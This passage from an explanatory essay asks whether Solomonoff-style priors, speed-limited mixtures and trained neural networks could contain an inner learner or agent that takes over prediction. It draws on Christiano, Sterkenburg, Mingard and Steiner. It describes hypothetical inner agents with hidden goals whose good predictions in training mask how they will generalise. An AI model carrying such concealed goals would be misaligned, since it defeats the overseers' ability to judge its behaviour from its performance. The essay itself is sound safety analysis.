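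*Some problems with making induction benign* argues that a speed prior is unlikely to work, because a hypothesis could avoid the penalty on running time by not simulating the aliens. A short, fast program could instead reason abstractly about how likely it is that aliens control this Earth and what they would want. One reader doubted this, since the program would still have to know which message the aliens had chosen. The dispute seems to depend on how much anyone can work out about a civilisation without simulating it, and nobody in the exchange estimated this.

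A heavier penalty would exclude more. According to the same post, Christiano thinks that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means that a network uses the same parameters in many places, much as a loop in a program uses the same instructions many times. Without it, every step of a computation needs its own parameters, and training has to set each of them correctly. If each step added one bit to the penalty, a million steps would add a million bits, compared with about 20 under the milder penalty. But this would also penalise useful programs that repeat a simple step many times, including those that directly simulate any physical process.

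### Mixtures with fixed limits

We can limit program length and running time instead of penalizing them. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposes an equally weighted mixture of all N-bit programs that run for at most T steps. This mixture is computable and keeps a version of the regret bound. If a predictor needs only K bits, the remaining N − K bits can be anything, so it accounts for 2^(N − K) of the 2ᴺ programs. Its weight is therefore 2⁻ᴷ, and the mixture loses at most K bits more than the predictor does.

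A mixture like this can't contain itself. Running all of its programs may take up to 2ᴺ · T steps, far more than any one of them may use. A small version of Sterkenburg's argument from Putnam shows that no shortcut can bring the mixture within its own limits with room to spare. If one could, a program that always prints the symbol to which the mixture gives the lower probability would also fit within the limits. The mixture would then lose at least one bit on every symbol of that program's output, but it can lose at most N bits in total.

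Priors that need less computation still fit within a fixed limit. With a limit of 10¹² steps, one component can run all of the 29-bit programs, about 537 million, for 1,000 steps each. Laplace's prior also fits, and so does an interpreter for a better language if it doesn't slow its programs down too much. The derivation for competitive priors applies to all of these without change, so fixed limits don't prevent an inner prior from taking over.

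They may even encourage it. Another commenter notes that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. This removes both the direct route and the agents who evolve in simulated universes, leaving approximations and efficient learners. The mixture might find a better learning algorithm with its own sensible prior. The commenter who proposed the mixture was content with this, since scientists also use approximations, and wanted only a computable predictor that worked well. The reply was that we can't infer from good performance so far how such a learner will generalise or whether it has goals.

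The choice of limits also matters. Neth showed that computable approximations to a universal prior don't always converge with one another, so two such mixtures may never agree.

### What trained networks can tell us

Christiano extends his argument to neural networks. Training selects one of a vast number of possible sets of parameters, and the network's structure and the training method make some functions more likely to result than others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats this tendency as the network's prior. In Christiano's view, this prior is wrong in the same sense as M, so training might also produce an inner learner with a better one.

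Sterkenburg discusses an experiment that gives some direct evidence about this prior, from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025). They chose a network's parameters at random, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed. The functions were Boolean, meaning that they take a fixed number of zeros and ones and return a single zero or one. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is an estimate of its complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression. This pattern hardly depended on how the experimenters drew the parameters.

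Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, in which every hypothesis is possible and simpler ones are exponentially more likely. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the comparison adds little, since Lempel–Ziv is only one compression method among many. He would rather ask which kinds of data suit this particular bias.

His criticism applies especially to indirect routes, because they depend on kinds of simplicity that Lempel–Ziv compression misses. The method mainly shortens stretches that repeat earlier ones. It can compress almost nothing in the digits of π, although a short program prints them, and it would do no better with the output of a short program that first builds an interpreter. Also, a Boolean function of seven inputs is a fixed table of 128 bits and doesn't learn from a growing sequence, so the experiment has no sequence for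 an inner prior to predict.

Networks that predict sequences are closer to the case we need. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it reads a text, yet its predictions adapt to what it has read, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose we train a network on many sequences of coin flips, choosing a new bias at random for each sequence, with all biases equally likely. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on such sequences is Laplace's prior. If training succeeds, then after ten 1s the network will give a probability close to 11/12 that the next flip is also a 1, although nobody programmed that rule into it. Training has then produced an inner prior that the network applies to each new sequence.

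We could also generate the training sequences by running random programs with a time limit. The ideal network would then behave like a limited version of M that contains priors that take less compute.

This inner prior has no goals, but it can still generalise badly. If every training sequence has 100 flips, the training loss depends only on predictions within the first 100. One network may keep following Laplace's rule after that, while another switches to a probability of one half, and both have the same training loss. Which one we get depends on the prior implicit in the training method. In this case we can find out by testing the network on longer sequences, because we know the right predictions.

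Such a network shows that training can lead to an inner prior, but not that the inner prior has a 2^(G − k) share of any total weight. Training adjusts a single set of parameters and doesn't keep an explicit mixture with weights we could add up. We also can't tell from accurate predictions alone whether a network contains an agent, since an agent with a reason to predict well would make the same predictions.

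Steiner doubts that the two cases are closely related. Agents appear in M because some short programs run whole universes for an extremely long time, and no network has the computing power for that. If agents appear in trained networks, they will appear because pursuing goals helps solve problems, so we can learn little about one case from evidence about the other. Christiano is unsure how serious the problem will be in practice, but he wants to solve it anyway so that safety doesn't depend on facts about future systems that nobody knows yet.
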